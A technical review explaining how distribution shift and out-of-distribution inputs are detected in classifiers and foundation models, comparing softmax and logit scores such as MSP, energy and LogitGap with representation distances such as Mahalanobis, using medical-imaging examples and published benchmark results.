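# Detecting distribution shift in foundation models from softmax outputs and from representations

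## Distribution shift and the two places to look for it

Distribution shift is a statistical difference between the data developers use to build or check a machine-learning model and the data the model later runs on. A chest X-ray classifier developed at one hospital may run on images from a new scanner at another, or from a winter with far more pneumonia. Its error rate can then rise unnoticed, because the model still returns a label and a probability for every image. Correct diagnoses often arrive late or never, so hospitals need a way to detect the shift without them. They can look for it in the model's output probabilities or in the internal activations from which the model computes those probabilities.

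The problem also affects foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data and reuse for many tasks, often with frozen weights. In their survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) warn that these models are still limited by their training data and can give overconfident wrong answers on rare cases and in new domains.

### From input to prediction

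Suppose that the hospital's classifier has three classes: normal, pneumonia and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). An image enters the network, and successive layers turn its pixels into vectors of activations. The vector just before the output layer is the image's representation, or embedding, here written h. The head, a linear layer with weights W and biases b, converts it into one raw score per class, called a logit:

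z = Wh + b

Softmax then divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all C logits:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

The model predicts the class with the largest probability. If the logits for normal, pneumonia and effusion are 1, 4 and 0, their exponentials are about 2.7, 54.6 and 1, and the probability of pneumonia is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94.

An output score is any confidence or shift score computed from z or p. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class, which is 0.94 here. A representation score measures where h lies relative to stored examples, called the reference data. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) sort detectors the same way, into "head-side" and "feature-side" scores.

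Much detail is lost between the two points. In ViT-B/16, the image model that *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses as its main example, h has 768 entries, and MSP reduces them to a single number. Two images can therefore share an MSP of 0.94 while their representations are far apart. One image's representation might be close to those of the pneumonia cases on which the hospital checked the model, while the other image might be a knee X-ray.

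Shift can also be looked for in the outputs and representations of other kinds of foundation model. A language model's head produces one logit for each token, a word or word fragment, in its vocabulary. Tabular models such as TabPFN and TabICL, which Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) study in *When to Trust a PFN*, take a set of labelled rows (the "support set") together with the new rows and return class probabilities in one pass, without changing their weights. The representation can come from a different model than the one that makes the prediction. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) take probabilities from a diagnostic classifier and representations from a separate encoder trained without labels.

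### Kinds of shift

Let x be an input and y its correct label. Their joint distribution factors as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and three of the four standard kinds of shift are defined by which factor changes.

Under **covariate shift**, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a hospital's new scanner may change the grey levels of its images without changing which ones show pneumonia. A change in frequency alone, such as a larger share of female patients, also counts. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) simulated both forms. One simulation kept only images of "adequate" quality, a grade present in the original data, and another used images of insufficient quality, which the original data lacked. The model's performance fell considerably on these lower-quality images.

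**Semantic shift** introduces classes that are not in the reference data. For a patient with a collapsed lung, the three-class model's softmax still divides a total probability of 1 among normal, pneumonia and effusion, so any class it predicts is wrong.

**Class-prior shift**, which medical authors call prevalence shift, changes p(y) but not p(x|y). For example, pneumonia becomes more common, but pneumonia images look the same as before. Prevalence can differ greatly between hospital datasets. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports 36 malignant cases out of 78 in the test set from Duke, 27 out of 103 at Emory and 447 out of 449 in a third dataset, iCAD. Class-prior shift changes the correct probability for an unchanged image. If a cloudy patch appears in 80% of pneumonia images and 10% of the others, then by Bayes' rule a patient with the patch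 has a 47% chance of pneumonia when 10% of patients have the disease, and an 84% chance when 40% do. A model fitted to the first population would understate the risk in the second.

**Concept shift** changes p(y|x), so the same input has a different correct label. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of health centres that follow different annotation policies or grading scales. If the images stay the same, neither output scores nor representation scores can reveal this shift, because both depend only on the input. Detecting it requires fresh labels or knowledge of the new policy.

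In practice, moving a model to a new site usually mixes these kinds of shift. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer model developed on high-resolution scans of mostly younger men, then used with ordinary scanners on older patients. Both the equipment and the population have changed, and the model may also have learned to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk. The kind of shift matters because the remedies differ. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, a light recalibration of the outputs can often correct a change in prevalence, but the same correction may badly damage calibration when the cause is a new scanner.

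### Unusual compared with what?

All these definitions compare new data with some earlier distribution. For a classifier trained from scratch, this is normally the training set. A foundation model has several possible reference distributions, and an input can be typical of one but far outside another.

The pretraining corpus is the natural reference for judging what the model could have learned. Yang and colleagues give the example of a language model trained before 2023, which may assign more probability to Paris Saint-Germain than to Inter Miami when asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. But outsiders often do not know what the corpus contains, so they cannot measure how far new data is from it. Even a known corpus can be useless as a reference. TabPFN and TabICL learn from millions of synthetic tables, so comparing this month's patients with the pretraining data would reveal little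 about whether they resemble last year's. Nguyen and colleagues therefore define "in-distribution" by the support set and a series of calibration batches from the same source.

That choice falls under a second option, the adaptation data, which are the examples someone uses to fit a head, fine-tune the weights or fill the prompt. Developers can narrow this set. Shin and Kim, for example, keep only the training images that the classifier labels correctly, to capture what a correct prediction normally looks like.

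A third option is a sample from the setting where the model is used. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend a small sample representative of the data on which the model passed validation, and use at most 2,000 images for their chest and eye datasets. One of their encoders was trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, so every chest X-ray would count as out-of-distribution (OOD) if compared with its training data. When compared with the validation X-rays instead, the encoder was good at detecting changes of scanner and changes in the proportion of women. A sample from recent use matches current patients more closely, but it also includes existing faults. If the scanner was badly set last month, badly set images will be treated as normal.

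How unfamiliar a test set is depends on what the model was trained on. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier group test sets into near, middle and far bands by their distance from the training data. SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, falls in the middle band for models trained on CIFAR, a family of small-image datasets, and in the far band for models trained on TinyImageNet.

### Three tasks

Researchers use the same scores for three purposes. In OOD detection, they test whether a single input came from a different distribution than the reference data. In failure prediction, they rank the model's answers so that wrong ones receive lower confidence than right ones. In batch testing, they test whether a whole collection, such as a week's X-rays, still follows the reference distribution.

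Any two of these answers can differ. The model may correctly diagnose an unusual image from the new scanner, yet miss a faint early pneumonia in an ordinary image from the old one. Under semantic shift the first two tasks coincide, because the model misclassifies every input from an unknown class. Under class-prior shift a batch can change although no image in it looks unusual, as when 400 of 1,000 images show pneumonia and the hospital expects 100. Conversely, a single knee X-ray among 1,000 chest images should trigger an OOD detector but barely changes the batch as a whole.

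The geometry explains why one score rarely serves all three purposes. A classifier tends to err near the boundaries between classes, where the probabilities even out and MSP drops. Distance from the reference data grows in every direction, including directions that move an input further into one class's region and raise its MSP. A representation score therefore responds to many changes that don't affect the answer, while an output score misses unusual inputs that fall well inside a class's region.

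A batch can shift without making the model less accurate. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, on census income data, accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points after the shift, yet tests based on MSP and on nearest-neighbour distance detected the shift almost every time.

### Measuring a detector

An invented example with ten X-rays shows how researchers evaluate these scores. Five images come from the reference data, and the other five come from a new scanner and count as OOD. "Distance" stands for any representation score that increases as an image becomes less typical.

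| Image | Source | Model's answer | MSP | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | reference | right | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| B | reference | wrong | 0.62 | 1.4 |
| C | reference | right | 0.97 | 1.9 |
| D | reference | wrong | 0.71 | 2.3 |
| E | reference | right | 0.88 | 4.0 |
| F | new scanner | right | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| G | new scanner | right | 0.93 | 3.1 |
| H | new scanner | wrong | 0.66 | 3.6 |
| I | new scanner | right | 0.90 | 4.8 |
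| J | new scanner | wrong | 0.92 | 5.5 |

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For OOD detection, pairing each new-scanner image with each reference image gives 25 pairs. The new image has the larger distance in 21 of them (AUROC 0.84). A low MSP should signal trouble, but the new image has the lower MSP in only 12 (0.48). For failure prediction, MSP does better than distance. Across the 24 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong answer has the lower MSP in 22 (0.92) and the larger distance in 14 (0.58). The model gets three of five images right on each scanner, so accuracy has not changed even though the population has. Image J is the case that worries hospitals most, a confident error on an input far from anything in the reference data.

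The other two measures fix a threshold. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With five reference images, that means accepting all five. For distance, the threshold is then 4.0, which also accepts F, G and H, so FPR@95 is 60%. The true-positive rate at 5% false alarms is the share of OOD inputs flagged at the same threshold, which is 40% here (I and J). For single inputs, the two figures always add up to 100%. Nguyen and colleagues apply the true-positive rate to batches, so a false alarm in their results is an alarm on a whole batch of normal data.

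Image E alone accounts for most of that poor FPR@95. If its distance were 2.5 instead of 4.0, AUROC would rise only from 0.84 to 0.92, but FPR@95 would drop from 60% to 20%. None of the three measures reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If ten of 1,000 images are OOD, a detector that catches nine of them at a 5% false-alarm rate also flags about 50 normal images, so most of its alarms are false.

The reversal in the table also occurs in practice. Across 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, Shin and Kim found that MSP predicted the errors of ViT-B/16 with an average AUROC of 0.85. Nearest-neighbour distance averaged 0.49, and Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the data spread in each direction, averaged 0.42. The gap was much smaller on ConvNeXt-B, where MSP scored 0.85 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.81. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports 0.92 for MSP and 0.82 for a simple distance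 to class centres, from a single run on one small CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Where the two families come from

The softmax baseline comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing how to evaluate detectors by reusing existing datasets as the unfamiliar data. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated error prediction and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as two problems and tried maximum softmax probability (MSP) on both. The probabilities were misleading when taken at face value, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. But real digits tended to score even higher, and MSP separated them from the noise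 with an AUROC of 0.90. On CIFAR-10, MSP reached an AUROC of 0.93 for detecting errors and 0.95 for detecting photographs of scenes as OOD. It did much worse when the new data resembled the training data, with an AUROC of 0.61 for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on blog posts.

Two years later, *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) moved the measurement to the representation. Lee and colleagues argued that softmax can give high confidence to abnormal inputs far from the decision boundary, so they scored each input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. With CIFAR-100 as the reference and LSUN, a set of scene photographs, as the OOD data, their detector caught 90.9% of OOD images while accepting 95% of normal ones. ODIN, an improved softmax method, caught 45.6%.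 But last-layer distance alone did worse than ODIN when the reference was CIFAR-10 and the OOD data was SVHN. It caught 54.5% of OOD images, compared with 86.6% for ODIN and 32.5% for MSP. Lee and colleagues reached 96.4% only after they also perturbed each input slightly and combined distances from several layers.

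## What softmax and logit scores keep and lose

A classifier can discard information at two steps between the representation and a confidence score. The head may give different representations the same logits, and maximum softmax probability (MSP) then reduces all the logits to a single number. How much each step discards depends mainly on the number of classes.

### Directions that the head ignores

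Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The chest X-ray classifier's logits of 1, 4 and 0 gave pneumonia a probability of 0.94. Logits of 11, 14 and 10 give the same probability, because adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels.

Each difference is a linear function of the representation h:

z_j − z_k = (w_j − w_k)·h + (b_j − b_k)

Here w_k is the row of W for class k. If h moves by a vector v, the difference between the logits for classes j and k changes by (w_j − w_k)·v. So the probabilities stay the same whenever v is perpendicular to every w_j − w_k. With C classes, at most C − 1 of these vectors are independent, so a representation with D entries has at least D − (C − 1) independent directions that don't affect any probability. For ten classes and 768 features, that is 768 − 9 = 759 directions. For the three-class X-ray model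 it would be 766.

The representation can move any distance along these directions without changing any probability at all, so no score computed from the softmax output can detect the movement. Using the raw logits recovers at most one more direction, the one that raises all ten logits equally. The other 758 have no effect on the logits either.

With 1,000 classes the count is different. W now has 1,000 rows and only 768 columns, so it can have full column rank, which means that different representations always produce different logits. An engineer could then work backwards from the logits to h, and the head would have lost nothing. The complete list of probabilities usually preserves h too, unless some direction raises all 1,000 logits equally. But Shin and Kim point out that MSP still reduces the features to one number. Its gradient, which gives the direction in which MSP rises fastest,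 is

∇MSP = p_m (w_m − Σ_k p_k w_k)

where m is the predicted class. This is a single vector. A small step along it changes MSP, while a small step in any of the 767 directions at right angles to it leaves MSP unchanged to first order. Any change that remains shrinks with the square of the step.

The gradient also shrinks as confidence rises. The bracket equals the sum of p_k(w_m − w_k) over the classes the model did not predict, and those classes share a total probability of only 1 − MSP. At an MSP of 0.999, the gradient is at most about a thousandth as long as the longest difference w_m − w_k. MSP is therefore almost flat in all 768 directions for very confident predictions.

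Shin and Kim note that their result about the 767 directions is local, because the gradient points a different way for each input. A long step in one of these directions can still change MSP, which is not true of the 759 exact directions of a ten-class head. The result also gives only a necessary condition. A signal that adds something to MSP must vary in directions that MSP misses, but those directions may contain nothing useful. For example, a column of random numbers appended to h and given zero weight in the head would not affect MSP, but it would hold no useful information either.

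A Mahalanobis distance is a single number, like the MSP, so it is also insensitive to first order in 767 of the representation's 768 directions. The number of insensitive directions therefore doesn't by itself favour representation scores. But representations at the same Mahalanobis distance from a class centre lie on a closed surface around it, whereas those with the same MSP can lie arbitrarily far from the data. Shin and Kim built a detector to test whether this difference helps with failure prediction.

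### An example in three dimensions

Suppose a representation has three coordinates and there are two classes, A and B. The first two coordinates are the logits, and the head gives the third a weight of zero. Class A is centred on (4, 0, 0) and class B on (0, 4, 0), and the reference data spread around each centre with a standard deviation of 0.5 on every axis. An MSP threshold of about 0.94 accepts 95% of the reference data, as does a threshold of about 1.4 on the distance to the nearest centre.

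| Input | MSP | Distance from nearest centre | Which score flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 6) | 0.982 | 6.0 | distance |
| (12, 0, 0) | 0.999994 | 8.0 | distance |
| (2, 2, 0) | 0.500 | 2.8 | both |
| New class at (4, 0, 0) | 0.982 | 0.0 | neither |

The input at (4, 0, 6) is twelve standard deviations from the centre of class A along the axis that the head does not use, so its MSP is the same as at the centre. If the third coordinate represents something harmless, such as image brightness, the model's answer is still right.

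The input at (12, 0, 0) has moved deeper into class A's region along an axis that the head does use, so MSP rises. Directions with zero weight therefore only partly explain confident errors.

At (2, 2, 0) the two logits are equal, so MSP falls to 0.5. The distance is also well above its threshold. Softmax handles this kind of unusual input well, although an ordinary image that is hard to classify could produce the same MSP.

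The last input belongs to a new class, but the network has mapped it exactly onto the centre of class A. No score computed from h can detect that the class is new, whether the score uses the head or a distance. The distinguishing information was lost in an earlier layer, and only that layer, another model or the original input could reveal it.

### Why confidence can grow far from the data

The behaviour at (12, 0, 0) is common to a large family of networks. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up almost any input to such a network can bring its confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

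A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Once it is fixed which units are positive, the whole network is a linear formula plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, with one such formula in each. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually stay in one of them for good. There, the logit for class k is

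α(v_k·x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k no longer change. The class with the largest v_k·x pulls ahead of all the others by a margin that grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical vectors v_k in a region. Hein and colleagues think identical vectors would hardly ever occur in a normally trained network. The theorem also requires the network to be built from layers that preserve the piecewise-linear form, such as convolutions, residual connections and pooling. The proof does not cover a vision transformer like ViT-B/16, because attention and layer normalisation do not have that form. Finally, the theorem assumes that inputs are unbounded, but image pixels have a limited range of values.

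Hein and colleagues tested how much the last condition matters. They multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger factors until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was only 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the resulting images had pixels brighter than the valid maximum. But when the researchers brought the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence on each of the four datasets. So classifiers can still make very confident predictions on noise when inputs are bounded, even though the limit in the theorem no longer applies.

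Dividing the logits by a constant does not help, because the gap between the largest logit and the others still grows without limit. Hein and colleagues instead trained networks to have low confidence on noise images and in a small neighbourhood around each one. For CIFAR-10, this raised the median multiplier from 8.1 to 45.3 and MSP's AUROC for detecting SVHN images from 0.85 to 0.98. The AUROC stayed at about 0.85 for CIFAR-100 images, which are ordinary photographs of unfamiliar objects and look much more like the training data.

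The paper also proves that radial basis function networks, which compute each class score from distances to the training points, by contrast give every class nearly the same probability far from all of those points. High confidence far from the data therefore results from how the logits are computed and is not inherent in softmax.

### A partial defence of softmax confidence

Softmax is useful for OOD detection, although the theorem suggests it should be close to useless. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99 for it across datasets and architectures, and set out to explain why it works as well as it does.

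Pearce and colleagues argue that the arrangement of the classes partly explains how well MSP detects unfamiliar inputs. MSP detects an unfamiliar input only if it lands closer to a boundary between classes than nearly all of the training data. Trained heads tend to have weight vectors of similar length that point in evenly spread directions, which leaves a large low-confidence region between the classes. Pearce and colleagues tested the effect by fixing the head's weights in several arrangements and training the rest of a small network on three MNIST digits. Accuracy was around 99.5% every time, but only evenly spread weights, or weights left free to train, gave high AUROCs for detecting pictures of clothing. Accuracy on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to how a model's confidence will behave on unfamiliar data.

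The rest of their answer concerns the features. The last layers of a deep network respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these patterns, so its representation tends to be shorter, and the patterns that do appear tend to come in odd combinations. For C evenly spread weight vectors of length 1, Pearce and colleagues summarise the effect as

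MSP ≈ 1 / (1 + (C − 1) exp(−‖h‖ (1/(C − 1) + cos θ)))

where ‖h‖ is the length of the representation and θ is its angle to the predicted class's weight vector. With ten classes, a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 give an MSP of 0.9996. If the length halves and the cosine falls to 0.5, MSP drops to 0.70. But if only the cosine falls and the length stays at 10, MSP is still 0.98. An odd combination of strongly activated features can thus go almost unnoticed.

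To test whether this filtering happens, Pearce and colleagues reduced MNIST digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them and then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently all contained traces of the digits it took them for.

Pearce and colleagues also question how much the theorem matters in practice. Scaling up an input creates an outlier in a two-dimensional diagram, but scaling up a picture of a digit only makes the same digit brighter, and real images have a maximum brightness. This is a fair reply to the idea that confidence must rise with distance, but it is weaker against the noise images that Hein and colleagues brought back into the valid range, which still received very high confidence. The two papers mostly disagree about which unfamiliar inputs matter. Pearce and colleagues restrict their claims to unrelated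 datasets and do not consider inputs that someone has searched for or altered to fool the network.

Pearce and colleagues then estimated how much of the remaining error comes from softmax and how much from the representation. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five small-image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. Softmax entropy, a score similar to MSP, averaged an AUROC of 0.884, while a density model fitted to the representations reached 0.926. They attribute this 4.2-point difference to inputs that softmax places in its confident regions and to ambiguity between the training classes. They attribute the 7.4 points between 0.926 and a perfect AUROC of 1 to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same representation, as in the last row of the three-dimensional example.

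By these figures, the representation causes more of the failure than softmax does. But the split assumes that the density model is accurate, and any error the model makes is counted as overlap, so the 4.2 points are better treated as a minimum for what softmax loses. That loss ranged from 2.0 points for CIFAR-100 to 9.7 for Fashion-MNIST.

Both problems nearly disappeared with a pre-trained model. An EfficientNet-B1 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on one of five specialised datasets reached an average AUROC of 0.990 with MSP and 1.000 with the density model. The test was easy, though, because the datasets covered very different subjects, including satellite images, flowers, pets and bean leaves, so a detector did not need to be sensitive to tell them apart.

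### Other scores from the probabilities

Entropy, GEN and temperature scaling are meant to improve on MSP without retraining the model. All three use the softmax probabilities or the logit differences that determine them. In the two-class example there is only one logit difference, so each score ranks the inputs in the same order as MSP. These scores can improve on MSP only when there are three or more classes.

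**Entropy** measures how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Higher entropy means more uncertainty. Unlike MSP, entropy depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same MSP as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. When MSP is close to 1, little probability remains to divide, so the two scores usually agree. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports both for six sets of CIFAR-10 models, and their AUROCs never differ by more than 0.6 percentage points. Entropy can help more when there are 100 classes. In the ResNet-18 experiment by Pearce and colleagues, using entropy instead of MSP raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 0.786 to 0.806.

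The choice of random seed can affect detection more than the choice between softmax and logit scores. *Generative Cross-Entropy* reports a mean AUROC of 0.884 for detecting SVHN using entropy after ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 0.034 across seeds. In some runs, the network labelled house numbers as CIFAR-10 objects with high confidence, although the architecture and training data were the same in every run.

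**GEN**, or generalised entropy, gives more weight to small probabilities. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier define it over the M most probable classes as

GEN = Σ_k p_k^γ (1 − p_k)^γ

with an exponent γ between 0 and 1, and use its negative as the confidence score. Suppose that γ is 0.1. A class with a probability of 0.0001 then contributes 0.40 to the sum, compared with 0.63 for a class with a probability of 0.01. In ordinary entropy, the less likely class would contribute only about 2% as much as the other. GEN can therefore separate two confident predictions by the pattern of their very small probabilities. Limiting the sum to M classes stops hundreds of irrelevant ones from dominating it.

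**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by a constant T before softmax:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Dividing the logits by a large temperature T brings the probabilities closer together without changing the predicted class. This can help when logit gaps are very large, because a computer may otherwise round the MSP of many inputs to exactly 1 and lose their order. Pearce and colleagues raised entropy's AUROC from 0.982 to 0.990 for the fine-tuned bean-leaf classifier just by dividing the logits by 10.

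Very high temperatures also change what the score measures. When T is much larger than the gaps between logits, MSP is approximately

(1/C) × (1 + average gap/T)

where the average gap is the mean difference between the largest logit and all C logits. At T = 1, MSP depends almost entirely on the closest competitors. At a very high temperature, a class with a negligible probability counts as much as the runner-up.

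Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used temperatures of up to 1,000 in their method, ODIN. They combined this with a small change to the input:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇_x log p_m(x; T))

ODIN nudges every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the model's confidence. This tends to raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them. To first order, the nudge adds ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels to the score. Those gradients depend on the entire network, so ODIN is the only score here that can reflect information missing from the logits. Temperature scaling alone can't do this. Like entropy and GEN, it ignores any change that leaves the differences between logits the same.

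In the original tests, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 34.7% of cropped TinyImageNet images as normal with MSP and 4.3% with ODIN. The comparison favours ODIN somewhat, because Liang, Li and Srikant chose T and ε for each OOD dataset using 1,000 images from that dataset. A hospital that does not know what kind of unfamiliar image will arrive has no such sample, although the paper reports that the choice of tuning data made little difference.

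### Scores from the raw logits

Softmax removes the overall level of the logits, but two other scores keep it. One is the **maximum logit**, the largest of the C logits. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends it as a baseline for models with many classes because logits, unlike softmax probabilities, do not have to sum to 1. If a model shown a photograph of a dog assigns a logit of 10 to each of two similar breeds and far lower logits to every other class, MSP is about 0.5. The maximum logit is still 10, which correctly suggests a familiar kind of image.

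**Energy** combines all the logits:

E = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it as a replacement for MSP, with a higher energy indicating a less familiar input. At T = 1 the scores have an exact relationship:

log MSP = maximum logit + E

Familiar inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy. These partly cancel when added to give log MSP, so MSP loses information about how familiar an input is. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image that have similar MSPs, 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

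The equation also shows that negative energy exceeds the maximum logit by −log MSP. This difference is only 0.01 when MSP is 0.99, so the two scores are nearly equal for confident predictions. As MSP approaches 1, its gradient approaches zero, but the gradients of the other two scores approach w_m, so both remain sensitive.

The three-dimensional example shows what the overall level of the logits adds. For both the maximum logit and negative energy, a threshold of about 3.2 accepts 95% of the reference data, and values below it count as unusual.

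| Input | MSP | Maximum logit | Negative energy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of class A | 0.982 | 4 | 4.02 | 0.0 |
| (1, −3, 0) | 0.982 | 1 | 1.02 | 4.2 |
| (7, 3, 0) | 0.982 | 7 | 7.02 | 4.2 |
| (4, 4, 0) | 0.500 | 4 | 4.69 | 4.0 |
| (12, 0, 0) | 0.999994 | 12 | 12.00 | 8.0 |
| (4, 0, 6) | 0.982 | 4 | 4.02 | 6.0 |

The two logit scores detect (1, −3, 0), which MSP misses. But they treat higher logits as more normal, so they rate (7, 3, 0) and (12, 0, 0) as more normal than the class centre. They also accept (4, 4, 0), which MSP flags because the classes are tied. Neither they nor MSP can detect the input at (4, 0, 6).

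Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, which would make it a principled measure of how familiar an input is. One reason to doubt this is that the usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it does not change if every logit for an image rises by the same amount. Training therefore does not directly fix the overall level of the logits, which energy measures. If familiar images do have lower energy, that is a by-product of how the network learns, and it may not hold for every network.

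The experimental results are similarly mixed. With a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that energy lowered the average FPR@95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On SVHN alone, FPR@95 fell from 48.5% to 35.6%. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) later reported that with a ResNet-50, also on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, energy raised FPR@95 from 25.8% to 35.2%.

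### LogitGap

The score that Liang, Hou and colleagues propose, LogitGap, is the average difference between the largest logit and the next ones down:

LogitGap = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j=2..N} (z'_1 − z'_j)

where z'_1, z'_2 and so on are the logits in descending order. The score rests on their observation that familiar images tend to have one high logit and low ones elsewhere, while unfamiliar images have a flatter profile.

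Suppose a four-class model gives logits of 8, 4, −4 and −4 for one image and 8, 4, −1 and −1 for another. Both images have an MSP of 0.982, because the last two classes have almost no probability. LogitGap over all four classes is 9.3 for the first image and 7.3 for the second. It captures differences among unlikely classes that barely affect MSP, and it does not level off as confidence rises. However, it does not capture the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves LogitGap unchanged, so it would miss (1, −3, 0) in the three-dimensional example, just as MSP does.

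If N includes every class, LogitGap ranks inputs in nearly the same order as MSP at a very high temperature, because both then depend on the average gap. Liang, Hou and colleagues prove that LogitGap does at least as well as MSP when the temperature exceeds 2(C − 1), which is 1,998 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With logits of ordinary size, the two scores rank inputs almost identically at such temperatures, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a large improvement at lower ones.

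Unlike the other scores, LogitGap can drop the least likely classes, whose logits are much the same for familiar and unfamiliar images, and keep only the N most likely. Liang, Hou and colleagues either set N to 20% of the classes or choose it using up to 100 familiar images and artificial outliers, made by mixing those images' features and adding noise. Results were fairly stable for N between 20% and 50% of the classes.

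Their main tests use CLIP, an image–text model that computes its logits by comparing an image with the names of the classes. Without training CLIP further, they used ImageNet as the reference data and three collections of images from other classes as OOD data. In a separate test, they trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and used six OOD datasets, ranging from CIFAR-100 to handwritten digits. The table shows the averages, with N fixed at 20% of the classes for the CLIP result.

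| Score | CLIP, FPR@95 | CLIP, AUROC | ResNet-50, FPR@95 | ResNet-50, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.8% | 0.772 | 37.2% | 0.898 |
| Maximum logit | 77.5% | 0.770 | 48.2% | 0.899 |
| Energy | 81.6% | 0.748 | 48.3% | 0.900 |
| ODIN | not tested | not tested | 63.8% | 0.863 |
| GEN | not tested | not tested | 41.0% | 0.903 |
| LogitGap | 75.2% | 0.792 | 34.9% | 0.906 |

LogitGap came first in every column, but its lead over MSP was small. With CLIP on ImageNet, it still accepted three-quarters of the OOD images. The improvement was larger when the reference data had only 100 ImageNet classes, with FPR@95 falling from 49.9% to 44.2%. These figures come from the team that designed the score, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence.

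On the ResNet-50, the older alternatives to plain MSP (maximum logit, energy, ODIN and GEN) surprisingly all had a worse FPR@95 than MSP, although three of the four had a slightly better AUROC. Maximum logit and energy performed almost identically, as the equation linking them suggests. None of these alternatives is a safe default for a new model, and a developer who picks one based on its original paper may end up with a worse detector than MSP.

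LogitGap also helped less when the images changed in style but not in class. Liang, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on one image per ImageNet class with an existing method, ID-Like. For images from other classes, adding LogitGap lowered the average FPR@95 from 79.1% to 71.7%. For sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs of ImageNet's own classes, adding LogitGap lowered the average only from 67.8% to 65.6%.

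## Measuring distance from reference data in representation space

Representation scores compare h directly with stored reference data, so they can detect movement that leaves every logit unchanged. Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance and ViM require different stored data, but developers use them in the same way. They run the reference data through the frozen model once and store a summary of the representations, then compute how far each new input's representation lies from that summary. They set the threshold at the value that 95% of reference distances fall below, which requires no OOD examples. The threshold is best set on reference inputs left out of the summary, because a summary fits its own data better than new data. The problem is extreme for nearest-neighbour distance, because a stored input is at distance zero from itself.

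### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, although representations usually spread much further in some directions than in others. Suppose the reference data have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 0.5 along another, and a new input lies on each axis at Euclidean distance 3 from the centre. The input on the wide axis is one standard deviation out, like much of the reference data, while the other is six standard deviations out, where Gaussian data would almost never fall. Mahalanobis distance divides by the standard deviation along each axis, which gives distances of 1 and 6.

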